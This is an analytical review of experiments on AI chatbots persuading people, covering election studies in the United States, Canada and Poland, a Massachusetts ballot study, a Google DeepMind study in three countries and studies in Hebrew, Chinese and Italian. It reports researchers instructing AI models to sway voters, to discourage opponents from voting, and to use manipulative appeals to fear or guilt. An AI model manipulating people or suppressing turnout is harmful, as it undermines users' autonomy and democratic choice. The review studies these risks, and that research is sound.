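Every pair of studies in this record compared Americans with other Americans. For *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) ran the same four international relations experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The findings mostly held, and the researchers offer the same explanation as Coppock, that different kinds of people responded similarly. This is a good reason to expect that a persuasive argument will often work in more than one country. But all seven countries are democracies, and the researchers judged success by the direction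 of the effects, so an argument that moves Americans 5 points could move Nigerians 2 points or 10 and still count as a success.

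## Election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland

AI chatbots moved Canadian and Polish voters about three times as far as they moved Americans. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment before a national election in each of the three countries and a fourth before a ballot measure in Massachusetts. Party loyalty and media saturation in the United States could explain the gap, but so could several differences between the experiments themselves.

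### One design, three elections

Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, named the issue that mattered most to them and explained their views on it in writing. The researchers gave these answers to an AI, randomly assigned it to argue for one of the candidates and told it to be polite and fact-based. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, then rated their preference again. They knew they were talking to an AI but not which one. The instructions for the American experiment described the AI as neutral, which a campaign couldn't credibly say of its own chatbot.

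In the three national experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who heard the case for one candidate with people who heard the case for the other. No group chatted about something neutral, so the treatment effect is the difference between two groups pushed in opposite directions. If each AI moves its group by 5 points, the effect is 10. The large British study measured its 9.4-point effect against people who heard no arguments. A 10-point effect in an election experiment therefore represents about half as much movement per conversation as a 10-point effect in the British study would.

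The American experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, two months before the presidential election. Its 2,306 participants came in nearly equal numbers from two opt-in panels, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. Democrats made up 46 per cent, Republicans 38 per cent and independents 16 per cent. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a web search tool. Half the participants discussed a policy with it, and half discussed a personal quality such as integrity. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI and people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI were 2.9 points further apart than their initial preferences would predict (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). The pro-Harris AI raised the share who said they would vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points, compared with the pro-Trump AI, and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 2.2.

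In Canada, 1,530 people each discussed the April 2025 federal election with a GPT, DeepSeek or Llama model. Mark Carney led the Liberals and Pierre Poilievre led the Conservatives. The AI followed the standard instructions in about half the conversations, and in the others the researchers told it not to use facts. With the standard instructions, the effect was 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6). The share choosing each party also rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when the AI argued for that party rather than its rival.

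The Polish experiment had 2,118 participants, who talked in Polish to a GPT or DeepSeek model before the first round of the presidential election in May 2025. The leading candidates were Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, and Karol Nawrocki, a conservative historian. The researchers tested four sets of instructions, so only 523 people received the standard version, which had an effect of 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2). Stated intention to vote for Trzaskowski rose by 9.5 percentage points, and for Nawrocki by 6.3. The researchers did not measure actual votes, and they told the American participants before election day what the AI had been doing, to avoid influencing the election.

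### How much of the effect lasted

Lin and colleagues followed up only the American presidential experiment. They recontacted participants an average of 41 days later, and 84 per cent replied. Each point of change measured immediately after the conversation predicted about a third of a point of change at follow-up. The often repeated finding that a third of the effect survived a month is based on this result.

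That estimate doesn't rest on random assignment. Someone who was already wavering might have changed their view during the conversation and kept the new view for reasons unrelated to the AI. Directly comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this problem. The difference was about a quarter of the original effect, or less than one point, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. They argue that the direct comparison is too weak to detect so small an effect. In their simulations, where some of the effect always lasted, it found a significant effect in only 41 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 85 per cent for their preferred method. It is plausible that around a third of the original effect lasted, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Whether the larger Canadian and Polish effects lasted is unknown.

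### The size of the gap

Among people who initially opposed the AI's candidate, the AI moved Americans by roughly 2 to 4 points and Canadians and Poles by about 10. People who already supported that candidate moved much less, often because they were near the end of the scale, so the average movement in Canada and Poland was only about 5 points per conversation.

The Canadian effect exceeds the American one by 7.2 points, and the published standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4.5 to 9.8, so chance can't explain the gap. The close match between Canada and Poland is less certain. Their effects differ by only 0.1 points, but by the same calculation the true difference could be about 4 points in either direction.

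Part of the gap between the American effect and the larger Canadian and Polish effects comes from what people talked about. Every Canadian and Polish participant discussed a policy, while half the Americans discussed a candidate's character, which moved them less. The American results imply an effect of about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for character. In policy conversations alone, the Canadian and Polish effects were about 2.6 times the American one. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the published replies to the journal's referees, describes the gap in one place as an order of magnitude, but elsewhere gives the correct figure of two to three times.

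### Rival explanations

The experiments differed in much more than the nationality of the participants.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in points (95% interval) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Time before the vote | About two months | Probably under two weeks | Probably about a month or less |
| Contest | Presidential, two main parties | Parliamentary, several parties | Presidential, many candidates, then a runoff |
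| Language | English | English | Polish |
| AI | GPT-4o with web search | GPT, DeepSeek or Llama | GPT or DeepSeek |
| Subject | Policy or character | Policy | Policy |
| What the AI did about opponents' turnout | Tried to discourage them from voting | Avoided encouraging them to vote | Avoided encouraging them to vote |
| Average trust in AI (0–100) | 54 | 42 | 58 |
| Average political interest (0–100) | 61 | 59 | 64 |

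David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, and his colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump, and to a lesser extent Kamala Harris, that more facts made little difference. In the experiments, people who were more involved in politics tended to be persuaded less, which is consistent with this explanation because they had presumably heard more of the arguments before. But this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and involved people are also more partisan.

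Canadians moved much further than Americans, even though they seem to have had their conversations in the last days of their campaign, while the Americans still had two months of campaigning to come. The researchers added the Canadian experiment after receiving referees' reports, one of them dated 17 April 2025, and Canadians voted on 28 April. If voters became saturated over the course of a campaign, and so harder to persuade, the Americans should have moved most. Saturation could still explain the gap if it builds up over years rather than weeks, since Trump had been at the centre of American politics since 2015.

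Not all the Canadian and Polish candidates were new. Carney had never held elected office before 2025, but Poilievre had led his party since 2022, and Trzaskowski had narrowly lost the previous presidential election. The experiments could not test whether voters changed their minds more about the newcomers, because they used a single scale running from one candidate to the other. A move towards Carney could mean that someone thought better of him or worse of Poilievre. The communication researchers Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who refereed the paper and later wrote the commentary on it in *Nature*, raised this problem in their first referee report.

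Polarisation would produce the same pattern as saturation. American preferences were more fixed. Opening preferences and the randomly assigned conditions together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in final preferences in the United States, compared with about 79 per cent in Canada and Poland. Voters might keep their preferences out of party loyalty (polarisation) or because they already know the arguments (saturation), and these figures are consistent with either explanation.

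The paper's list of possible causes includes a difference between two-party and multi-party elections, added after a referee asked about it. The Polish data allow a partial test of this, though the paper doesn't use them that way. Participants said how they would vote in the first round, with its many candidates, and in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The AI's effect on support for Nawrocki was 6.3 percentage points in the first round and 13.3 in the runoff, and for Trzaskowski it was 9.5 and 11.4. The effect did not shrink when the choice was reduced to two candidates, which counts against the idea that a two-way choice is itself harder to influence. Decades of living under a two-party system might still make voters more loyal, though.

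The AI's instructions are another plausible explanation for the weaker American results. In the American experiment, the researchers told the AI to win opponents over and also to discourage them from voting, for instance by saying that one vote wouldn't change the outcome. A Trump supporter might have heard both that Harris was the better candidate and that voting was a waste of time. Lin and colleagues dropped the second goal in Canada and Poland, and they suspect that it made the American conversations less persuasive. It also hardly changed opponents' stated likelihood of voting.

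Other parts of the instructions probably mattered little. The Canadian version followed the American one so closely that it called Carney and Poilievre presidential candidates. In Poland, the researchers also tested a version without any of their advice on how to persuade, and the effect fell by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. None of the experiments varied the instruction to discourage voting, so its contribution is unknown. Researchers could measure it by including the instruction for half the participants in one country.

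The choice of model probably explains little of the gap. The three models used in Canada had similar effects, and counting only conversations with GPT models, the effects were 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland. Model updates between summer 2024 and spring 2025 may still have contributed to the gap.

The measured traits of the three samples don't explain why the results differed by country, though unmeasured differences in the sorts of people each panel attracted could. The Canadian sample trusted AI least of the three yet moved more than three times as far as the American one, even though Canadians who trusted AI more tended to move further. Political interest was similar in all three samples.

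Comparing the three countries can't separate these causes, because Canada and Poland resemble each other, and differ from the United States, in their party systems, the timing of the conversations, the subject matter and the instructions to the AI. The effects in Canada and Poland were also almost identical, so any of these differences could account for the results, alone or with others. An experiment on a less familiar American race, using the Canadian instructions, would help to narrow down the possible causes.

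### The Massachusetts ballot measure

The fourth experiment comes close to that. In the week before the November 2024 election, Lin and colleagues recruited 501 people for conversations about Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. The AI argued for the measure with participants who started out strongly opposed, against it with those who started out strongly in favour, and for a randomly assigned side with the rest. Some of the strong opponents and supporters instead talked to an AI that argued that cats are better than dogs, a neutral comparison that the other experiments lacked.

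Strong opponents who heard an AI argue for legalisation ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those who had talked about cats (6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters who heard the case against ended up 5.6 points less favourable (2.3 to 8.9). Among people in the middle, the gap between those who heard an AI argue for legalisation and those who heard one argue against it was 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5). The national experiments also compare two opposing persuaders, and this gap is more than twice the Canadian or Polish effect.

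Americans are not generally hard to persuade. Within about three months, the same research team found an effect of 2.9 points in the US presidential experiment and 22.7 points in Massachusetts, a larger difference than the one between the United States and Canada. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the Massachusetts figure excludes everyone with a strong opinion, and strong opinions were very common in the presidential experiment. But even strong supporters of legalisation moved at least as far, on the central estimate, as American voters did when an AI argued against their candidate.

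The result fits the idea that people move further on unfamiliar subjects, since few voters are likely to have spent years hearing arguments about licensing psychedelics. But the measure also had no party label and concerned a policy rather than a person, and the experiment did not include the instruction to discourage opponents from voting. The experiment therefore shows that nationality is not a sufficient explanation, but it does not show that familiarity is the right one, because weak party attachment would produce the same result.

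The effect was also quite specific. The AI changed views on legalising psychedelics by about as much as it changed voting intentions on the measure. It changed views on drug legalisation in general by only about half as much, except among strong supporters, and had no detectable effect on views about cannabis. Participants who wanted to please the researchers might have shifted their answers on all these questions, although they could also have guessed which one mattered. The estimates for strong opponents are imprecise because there were only 99 of them.

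How well these results apply to another country may depend more on the kind of contest than on the country. A Canadian referendum on an obscure subject could resemble the Massachusetts contest more than the Canadian federal election. The national experiments can't test this because they covered only one contest in each country.

### What held in all three countries

In all three countries, each AI moved people towards its candidate, whether that candidate was on the left or the right, and had its largest effects on people who initially opposed that candidate. This is what one would expect if the direction of an effect carries over more easily than its size.

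In all three countries, the AI was also more persuasive when it used facts, but the evidence is stronger for Canada and Poland. The American evidence is only a correlation, and the AI might have used more facts with people who were already receptive. The Canadian and Polish experiments ruled this out by randomly assigning some people to an AI instructed not to use facts. That instruction reduced the effect from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

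Besides facts, the researchers banned counterevidence, critical thinking and any other persuasion based on reasons, and one referee called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing". The AI used metaphors instead. In one Canadian conversation, it compared Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. The comparison therefore shows that reasoned argument, including facts, accounts for most of the persuasive effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts alone.

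Personalisation mattered much less. When the researchers told the AI in Poland to give participants a generic case and ignore what they had said, the persuasive effect fell by only 1.6 points, which could be chance (the interval runs from a fall of 6.0 to a rise of 2.9). The British study also found that personalisation added little, so this result has held in two countries and languages.

In each country, the AI arguing for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims. Vargiu and Nai call these claims substantially more inaccurate across countries, but on a scale from 0 to 100, the difference was about 22 points in the United States, 6 in Poland and 2 in Canada under the standard instructions. The American difference also appeared when the researchers had twelve other models write opening replies to the same participants.

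Another AI model, made by the search company Perplexity, rated the accuracy of the claims. Its ratings of 207 news articles agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and a politically balanced group of 801 Americans broadly agreed with its ratings of a sample of claims from the presidential experiment. Neither check used Canadian or Polish material, so the accuracy ranking of left and right is better established in the United States than in Canada or Poland. Less accurate models weren't more persuasive in any of the three countries, so the degree of inaccuracy doesn't help explain the size of the persuasive effect.

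### The referees on opt-in samples

The researchers added the Canadian and Polish experiments partly in response to the referees. The manuscript *Nature* first sent the referees covered only the United States and Massachusetts experiments, and one referee listed its focus on the United States among its main weaknesses. The researchers then chose Canada and Poland because both had important elections coming up and members of the team knew the countries well. These reasons are sensible, but they make the countries a convenience sample, like the participants.

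The same referee objected that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot "may be more open to new arguments", especially if they are already on a survey platform expecting to complete a task. Real voters might be distracted, cynical or unwilling to talk. The referee also asked how well the samples represented American voters and whether differences in digital literacy or political interest might change the results.

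The authors largely accepted the first point. They also warned that people who join panels and choose studies about AI may show larger effects than others, and that campaigns would struggle to get voters, particularly opponents, to talk to a chatbot. They conceded that the effects they found were not much larger than those of traditional political advertisements, particularly in the American presidential race.

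Their answer on representativeness is less convincing. They published the distribution of participants' age, education, political interest and other traits, and noted that other researchers often use the same platforms. These figures describe the samples but don't show how participants differ from voters. The authors also cited Canada and Poland as clear evidence that the results generalise. The new experiments do show that AI can persuade people in other political systems, but their participants had also agreed to take part in an online study, so the results barely address the referee's question about who was sampled.

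Vargiu and Nai asked as referees whether participants' everyday use of chatbots might drive the effect, and the authors added a question about it in Canada and Poland. Regular users moved slightly further in Canada, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Poland showed no sign of one. The authors concluded that these habits were not a key moderator. However, their intervals are wide enough to include a moderate difference, and a sample of panel members provides little evidence about people who avoid both chatbots and surveys.

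Another referee worried about people who dropped out partway through, since those who stayed might be more receptive to AI. About 6 per cent of the Americans who had answered the opening questions dropped out, as did about 10 per cent of the Canadians. In Poland, 11 per cent of those who started the study didn't finish. In each country, dropout was similar whichever candidate the AI supported, so it probably didn't distort the comparison between the two AIs. But it did remove some of the people least willing to talk to a chatbot, and the samples had probably attracted few such people already. The researchers couldn't examine when the Americans dropped out, because their software saved only completed conversations.

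## One experiment run in the United States, Britain and India

The American, Canadian and Polish election experiments differed in timing, subject and instructions, so comparing them can't show how much the country mattered. Running the same experiment in several countries removes some of those differences. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in a study published in March 2026, with 3,749 online crowd workers in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The Indian participants behaved quite differently from the other two groups, but the published results don't show whether the AI affected them differently.

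### The design

The study consisted of nine experiments, with one on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country. In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they rated their preference between two food supplements, one of which worked faster or better but carried more risk.

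Participants then learned more about the choice in one of three randomly assigned ways. About a third read six cards that favoured one side. Another third had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025. The researchers gave this "goal-only" AI the hidden goal of persuading the participant to take one side, but told it not to invent information or deceive. The rest talked to the same model, but the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

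Because the cards also argued for one side, the treatment effect in this study is how much more the AI persuaded people than reading the cards did. The British experiments that compared the AI with a neutral chat measured the whole effect of hearing the arguments, which is larger.

Akbulut and colleagues turned the ratings into two yes-or-no measures of belief change. Participants who initially opposed the position argued to them counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who already agreed with it, or started at exactly 50, counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

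Two further measures recorded actions. Participants could sign a petition on the policy and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to speak to an adviser and invest a bonus in the portfolio they had chosen. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but the researchers led participants to believe real money was at stake. Even so, in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

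### The AI's effect in the three countries combined

Akbulut and colleagues published the AI's effects only for the three countries combined. The table gives the percentage of participants in each group who showed each outcome.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Goal-only AI | Manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
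| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

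The researchers reported these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. On policy, 232 of the 508 opponents who talked to the goal-only AI changed sides, so the odds were 232 to 276, or 0.84. Among those who read cards, 174 of 553 changed sides, so the odds were 174 to 379, or 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.43 to 2.35). People who talked to the AI were about 45 per cent more likely to change sides, not 83 per cent, because 46 per cent of them did so compared with 31 per cent of the card readers.

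The AI's effects were largest in finance, where the odds ratios for the two belief measures ranged from 3.1 to 4.8. Its effects on actions were generally smaller. It raised petition signing and investment, but the difference in donations could easily be due to chance. It had no detectable effect on whether people requested an adviser or paid for a supplement.

In the health experiment, the manipulative AI changed more people's minds than the cards, but the goal-only AI strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards. Participants rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the chatbots in the other experiments. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. More persuasive cards reduce the AI's lead, which could also affect comparisons between countries. If the Indian policy cards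 were more convincing than the British ones, the AI would have a smaller lead in India even if its conversations were equally persuasive in both countries.

Indian participants made up 27 per cent of the sample, so the combined results don't prove that the AI beat the cards in India. In finance, for example, the share of people who changed sides was 28 or 29 percentage points higher with AI than with cards. If the AI had no lead in India, its lead in the other two countries would have to average about 39 points to produce that result. The AI probably had some lead in India too, but the paper doesn't report an estimate for India alone.

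### What differed between the countries

To compare countries, Akbulut and colleagues combined the three conditions and calculated how often people in each country showed each outcome. Each of the 12 outcomes differed between at least two countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons with the United Kingdom or the United States, India differed significantly. The two exceptions were the shares of British and Indian participants who changed sides on policy and on finance.

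On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than American and British participants, but they were more likely to sign petitions, ask for a health adviser and give up money.

The British and American results were more alike. According to the paper's text, 9 of 14 comparisons between them were not significant, but 12 outcomes allow only 12 comparisons. In the paper's full list of p-values, 7 comparisons were not significant and 5 were. The paper's statement that more than half showed no significant difference is still correct. The five significant differences include all three outcomes that involved money.

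Americans differed significantly from both Britons and Indians in changing sides over policy, but Britons and Indians did not differ detectably from each other. This result doesn't fit the contrast between Western and non-Western participants that Akbulut and colleagues describe as the main one.

The researchers' warning that results from one place may not hold in another is sensible, but these comparisons are weak evidence for it.

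### Why different rates don't mean different effects

A country's outcome rate is the share of its participants who changed sides, donated or had another outcome. The AI's effect is that rate among people who talked to the AI minus the rate among people who read cards. Two countries can have different outcome rates but the same AI effect, or the same outcome rate but different AI effects.

In the following invented example, a third of the participants in each country read cards and two thirds talked to an AI.

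| Invented country | Rate with cards | Rate with AI | Rate among everyone | Odds ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | 40% | 1.9 | 15 |
| B | 15% | 25.2% | 21.8% | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 40% | 4.0 | 30 |

Comparing countries' overall rates doesn't show whether the AI's effect differs between them. Countries A and B have very different overall rates, and with a thousand people in each, a test like the one Akbulut and colleagues used would almost certainly find a significant difference, even though the AI's effect, measured as an odds ratio, is the same in both. Countries A and C have identical overall rates, so the test would find no difference, although the AI's effect is much larger in C.

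Akbulut and colleagues say they combined the conditions because participants were spread about equally among them. The even spread prevents a country from having a higher rate just because more of its participants talked to the AI, but it doesn't separate the AI's effect from other causes of the difference in rates. Leaving out the participants who read cards wouldn't separate them either, because people in country A also have a higher rate than people in country B when both groups talk to an AI.

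Whether the AI has the same effect in A and B depends on the scale. The odds ratios are equal, but the AI gets 15 more people in every hundred to change sides in A and about 10 more in B. The relative increase is larger in B, where the AI multiplies the rate by nearly 1.7, compared with 1.5 in A. All three measures are valid. A regulator estimating how many voters a chatbot could win over needs the gap in percentage points. A psychologist who thinks that an argument gives everyone a similar push, and that some people were already closer to changing sides, might prefer the odds ratio.

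Lin and colleagues estimated a treatment effect within each country before comparing American, Canadian and Polish voters, so their comparison does not mix rates with effects.

### The largest gaps appeared where the AI did little

The published results contain some evidence about the source of the differences between countries. The AI had no detectable effect on four of the 12 outcomes: donating, asking for a financial adviser, asking for a health adviser and paying for a supplement. But India differed significantly from both other countries on all four. The three differences between India and the United Kingdom with the strongest statistical evidence (the smallest p-values) were all among these four.

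The paper's p-values, sample sizes and totals imply that roughly 23 per cent of Indian participants paid for a trial of a supplement, compared with about 8 per cent of Americans and 4 per cent of Britons. But in the three countries combined, people who read cards paid about as often as people who talked to the AI. The AI could have caused the gap between countries only if it made people more willing to pay in one country and less willing in another, by amounts that cancelled out. It is much more likely that the Indian participants were more willing to pay whether or not they had talked to an AI.

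Only two comparisons showed no significant difference between India and the United Kingdom. Both were about whether people changed sides, on subjects where the AI had a clear effect. The AI's effect could still have differed between those countries, as the example of countries A and C illustrates. But the pattern gives little reason to think that differences in persuasion caused most of the gaps.

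The contrast between beliefs and actions supports the same interpretation. Indian participants acted more often, but on policy and health they strengthened their beliefs less often. If the AI had simply been more persuasive in India, one would expect both to happen more often. A general readiness to sign, consult and spend would explain the actions without any difference in persuasion.

### What else varied

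Although the experiments shared a design, the researchers adapted much of the content to each country. This makes the choices more realistic for participants but harder to compare across countries.

The policy proposals mostly differed between countries. Indians considered replacing farm subsidies with cash payments, setting a national minimum wage and classifying gig workers as employees. Americans considered ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some Medicaid recipients to work and allowing police to use live facial recognition. Britons also considered facial recognition, along with high-speed rail and taxes on private schools. If Americans had firmer opinions about public broadcasting than Indians had about farm subsidies, the AI might have had less effect in the United States because of the topic rather than nationality. Comparing only the facial recognition conversations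 would remove this difference between Britain and the United States, but India had no matching proposal.

The investments also differed between countries. The safe fund offered to Americans and Britons might gain 8 per cent in a good year and lose 2 per cent in a bad one, while the one offered to Indians might gain 12 per cent or lose 5 per cent. The risky funds could move by 25 per cent in the United States and Britain and by 30 per cent in India.

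The health experiments are the most comparable across countries, because the paper lists a single set of supplements and reviews for all three. Indian participants still strengthened their preferences less often and took more action in those experiments, so differences in the policies and funds can't explain the whole pattern. But participants chose whether to consider sleep, digestion or inflammation, and people in different countries may have chosen differently.

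The bonuses also differed in value between countries. In the policy experiments, participants could donate from a bonus of $3 in the United States, £3 in the United Kingdom or ₹180 (about $2) in India. In the investment task, the bonus was $1 in the United States and £1 in the United Kingdom, but the Indian bonus is listed as ₹180 in the paper's text and ₹60 in the instructions shown to participants. Depending on which figure is right, an Indian participant was risking either about twice as much as an American or about two thirds as much. Local prices and incomes would also affect how much participants minded giving the money up.

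Recruitment may also have differed. Akbulut and colleagues say only that they used "crowd-working platforms". Researchers recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific for an earlier test of the same model, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In their acknowledgements, Akbulut and colleagues thank one person for help with collecting data in the United States and the United Kingdom, and 15 people for help in India. This suggests that they organised the Indian experiments differently, but it doesn't show how they found the participants. If the Indian platform attracted people unusually keen to cooperate with researchers, its members would sign and donate more often than other Indians.

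The published study materials are in English. If participants saw them in English, language excluded most of India's population from the study but few people in Britain or the United States. Trust in AI could also vary between the samples, and participants answered questions about it after the main task.

The AI may also have offered better evidence on one country's policies than on another's, so its effect could differ between countries even if their participants were equally easy to persuade.

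### Answering habits

People in different countries also answer surveys differently. They vary in how often they choose the ends of a rating scale rather than the middle, how readily they agree with a statement, and how readily they say yes to a request because refusing seems rude. These habits, which survey researchers call response styles, can make two populations look different even when their opinions are the same.

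A randomised experiment partly solves this problem. If politeness leads ten more people in every hundred to sign a petition, whether they read cards or talked to an AI, subtracting one group's rate from the other's cancels those ten, but comparing overall rates between countries does not. Response styles could therefore explain some of the differences Akbulut and colleagues found, including Indian participants' greater willingness to take action, without affecting how much the AI persuaded anyone.

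Random assignment doesn't cancel every response style, though, particularly when researchers turn a scale into a yes-or-no measure. Suppose that in two countries the cards move every opponent of a policy 4 points towards support, and an AI moves them 12. In the first country, opponents' initial ratings are spread evenly between 30 and 50, so the cards bring 20 per cent of them across the midpoint and the AI brings 60 per cent. In the second country, people use the whole scale, so opponents' initial ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 50. There, the cards bring 8 per cent across and the AI brings 24 per cent.

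The AI moves everyone equally far on the scale in both countries, but the share who change sides is 40 percentage points higher with the AI than with the cards in the first country and 16 points higher in the second. The odds ratios also differ, at 6 and about 3.6. Opponents in the second country might hold stronger opinions, or they might just prefer more extreme numbers. Either way, the smaller difference in the second country doesn't mean that the AI moved them less on the scale.

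Akbulut and colleagues collected the original 0–100 ratings, and using them would avoid the problem at the midpoint. They could also compare the three countries' opening ratings, which participants gave before any attempt to persuade them. If participants in one country used extreme numbers more often in these ratings, especially on the health questions, where the options were the same everywhere, that country's changes might not be comparable with those elsewhere.

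Using the original ratings wouldn't remove every difficulty, because people in one country may treat a move from 50 to 60 as a large change of mind while people in another treat it as a small one.

### The analysis that would answer the question

To find out whether the AI's effect differed by country, researchers need to estimate its lead over the cards separately in each country and then compare the estimates. For India and the United Kingdom, they could fit this equation:

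*log odds of the outcome = a + b × AI + c × India + d × (AI × India)*

Here "AI" equals 1 for people who talked to the AI and 0 for those who read cards, and "India" equals 1 for Indian participants and 0 for British ones. The coefficient *b* is the AI's effect in Britain, *c* is the difference between Indian and British card readers, and *d*, the one that matters here, is the difference between the AI's effect in India and its effect in Britain. The published comparisons mix *c* and *d*, so a large difference between countries could come entirely from *c*.

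In the invented example, *d* is zero for countries A and B because their odds ratios are equal. If the researchers instead fitted the equation to the rates, *d* would be about 5 percentage points. They should therefore report the effect on both scales, as well as the change in the original ratings.

Even this study may be too small to detect moderate differences between countries. Only 1,024 Indians took part in the policy experiment, and fewer than half of the policy participants overall started on the opposing side. By a rough calculation, the AI's odds ratio for changing sides would have to be a little more than twice as large in one country as in another for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. This calculation combines the two AI conditions and assumes that each country had a similar share of opponents. A nonsignificant result would therefore not show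 that the effects were the same. The original ratings would probably give more precise estimates, because they also include changes in opinion that don't reach the midpoint.

If the analysis found a difference between countries, the health experiments would be the best place to check it, because their content varied least. A difference that appeared only in the policy experiments could come from the proposals. A new experiment could reduce the remaining uncertainty by using some identical proposals in every country, scaling bonuses to local incomes and recruiting participants the same way everywhere.

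Outsiders can't calculate *d* from the published tables, which break the results down by condition or by country but never by both. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data publicly. King promises all the materials needed to rerun the experiments but doesn't mention the participants' answers. Those materials would help researchers repeat the study in a fourth country, but finding out whether the AI's effect differed between the first three requires either the individual answers or a table of outcomes for each condition in each country.

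## Persuasion in languages other than English

Suppose a chatbot shifts British people's opinions by 9 points in English but Brazilians' opinions by only 6 points in Portuguese. Brazilians might be less open to the same arguments, or the model might argue less well in Portuguese. The gap should close as developers improve the model's Portuguese, but only if the model is the cause.

Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with an ordinary experiment in Portuguese, because both the audience and the arguments differ from those in the British study. They could hold the audience constant by recruiting bilingual people and randomly assigning the language of each conversation. They could also hold the arguments roughly constant by having professional translators put an AI's English messages into Portuguese. No experiments of either kind on AI persuasion seem to have been published,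 so the evidence about audiences and the evidence about models come from separate studies.

The Polish election experiment is still the best evidence about audiences. The AI's effect there was almost the same as in Canada, where people talked to it in English. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a news account of that research, describes AI's persuasive power as robust across cultures and languages, which is a lot to conclude from one language other than English.

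### Hebrew, Chinese and Italian

Three further studies took place entirely in other languages. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared a Hebrew-speaking bot with human partners on questions of Israeli policy. *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) asked people in China to discuss their worries about genetically modified food with a chatbot. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the Italian project Talk2AI, which involved four weekly conversations about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics.

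| | Hebrew | Chinese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 200 | 813 | 770 |
| Recruitment | Public groups online | Two survey panels | One survey panel |
| AI | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 or a small Mistral model |
| What the researchers varied at random | AI or human partner; live chat or written paragraph | How much the AI knew about the participant | Which model the participant talked to |
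| Main result | 18 to 24 per cent of answers changed in every group | Average attitude rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale | Most people's convictions changed little from week to week |

None of the three studies had a group that heard no arguments, so the main results in the table are changes over time rather than treatment effects.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the rise in attitudes in the Chinese study would be about 14 points, compared with an average effect of 9.4 in the large British study. But Xi and colleagues' control group also talked to the AI, which received no information about those participants' background or opinions. The 14 points therefore combine the AI's influence with everything else that can change an answer, including second thoughts and a wish to please the researchers. Participants also rated the chatbot just before they rated genetically modified food for the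 second time, and someone who has just praised a conversation may feel some pressure to agree with it.

The randomised part of the Chinese study tested personalisation. When the AI had both a participant's demographic details and their view of the risks, attitudes rose by an extra 0.19 on the seven-point scale, or about 3 points out of 100. The 95 per cent interval runs from almost nothing to about 6 points. Neither kind of information made a detectable difference alone. One positive result in three comparisons is weak evidence, but the benefit could be larger than the half point or less found in Britain. The comparison may also understate the effect of tailoring, because every participant began by telling the chatbot what worried them, so even the generic version could respond to something personal.

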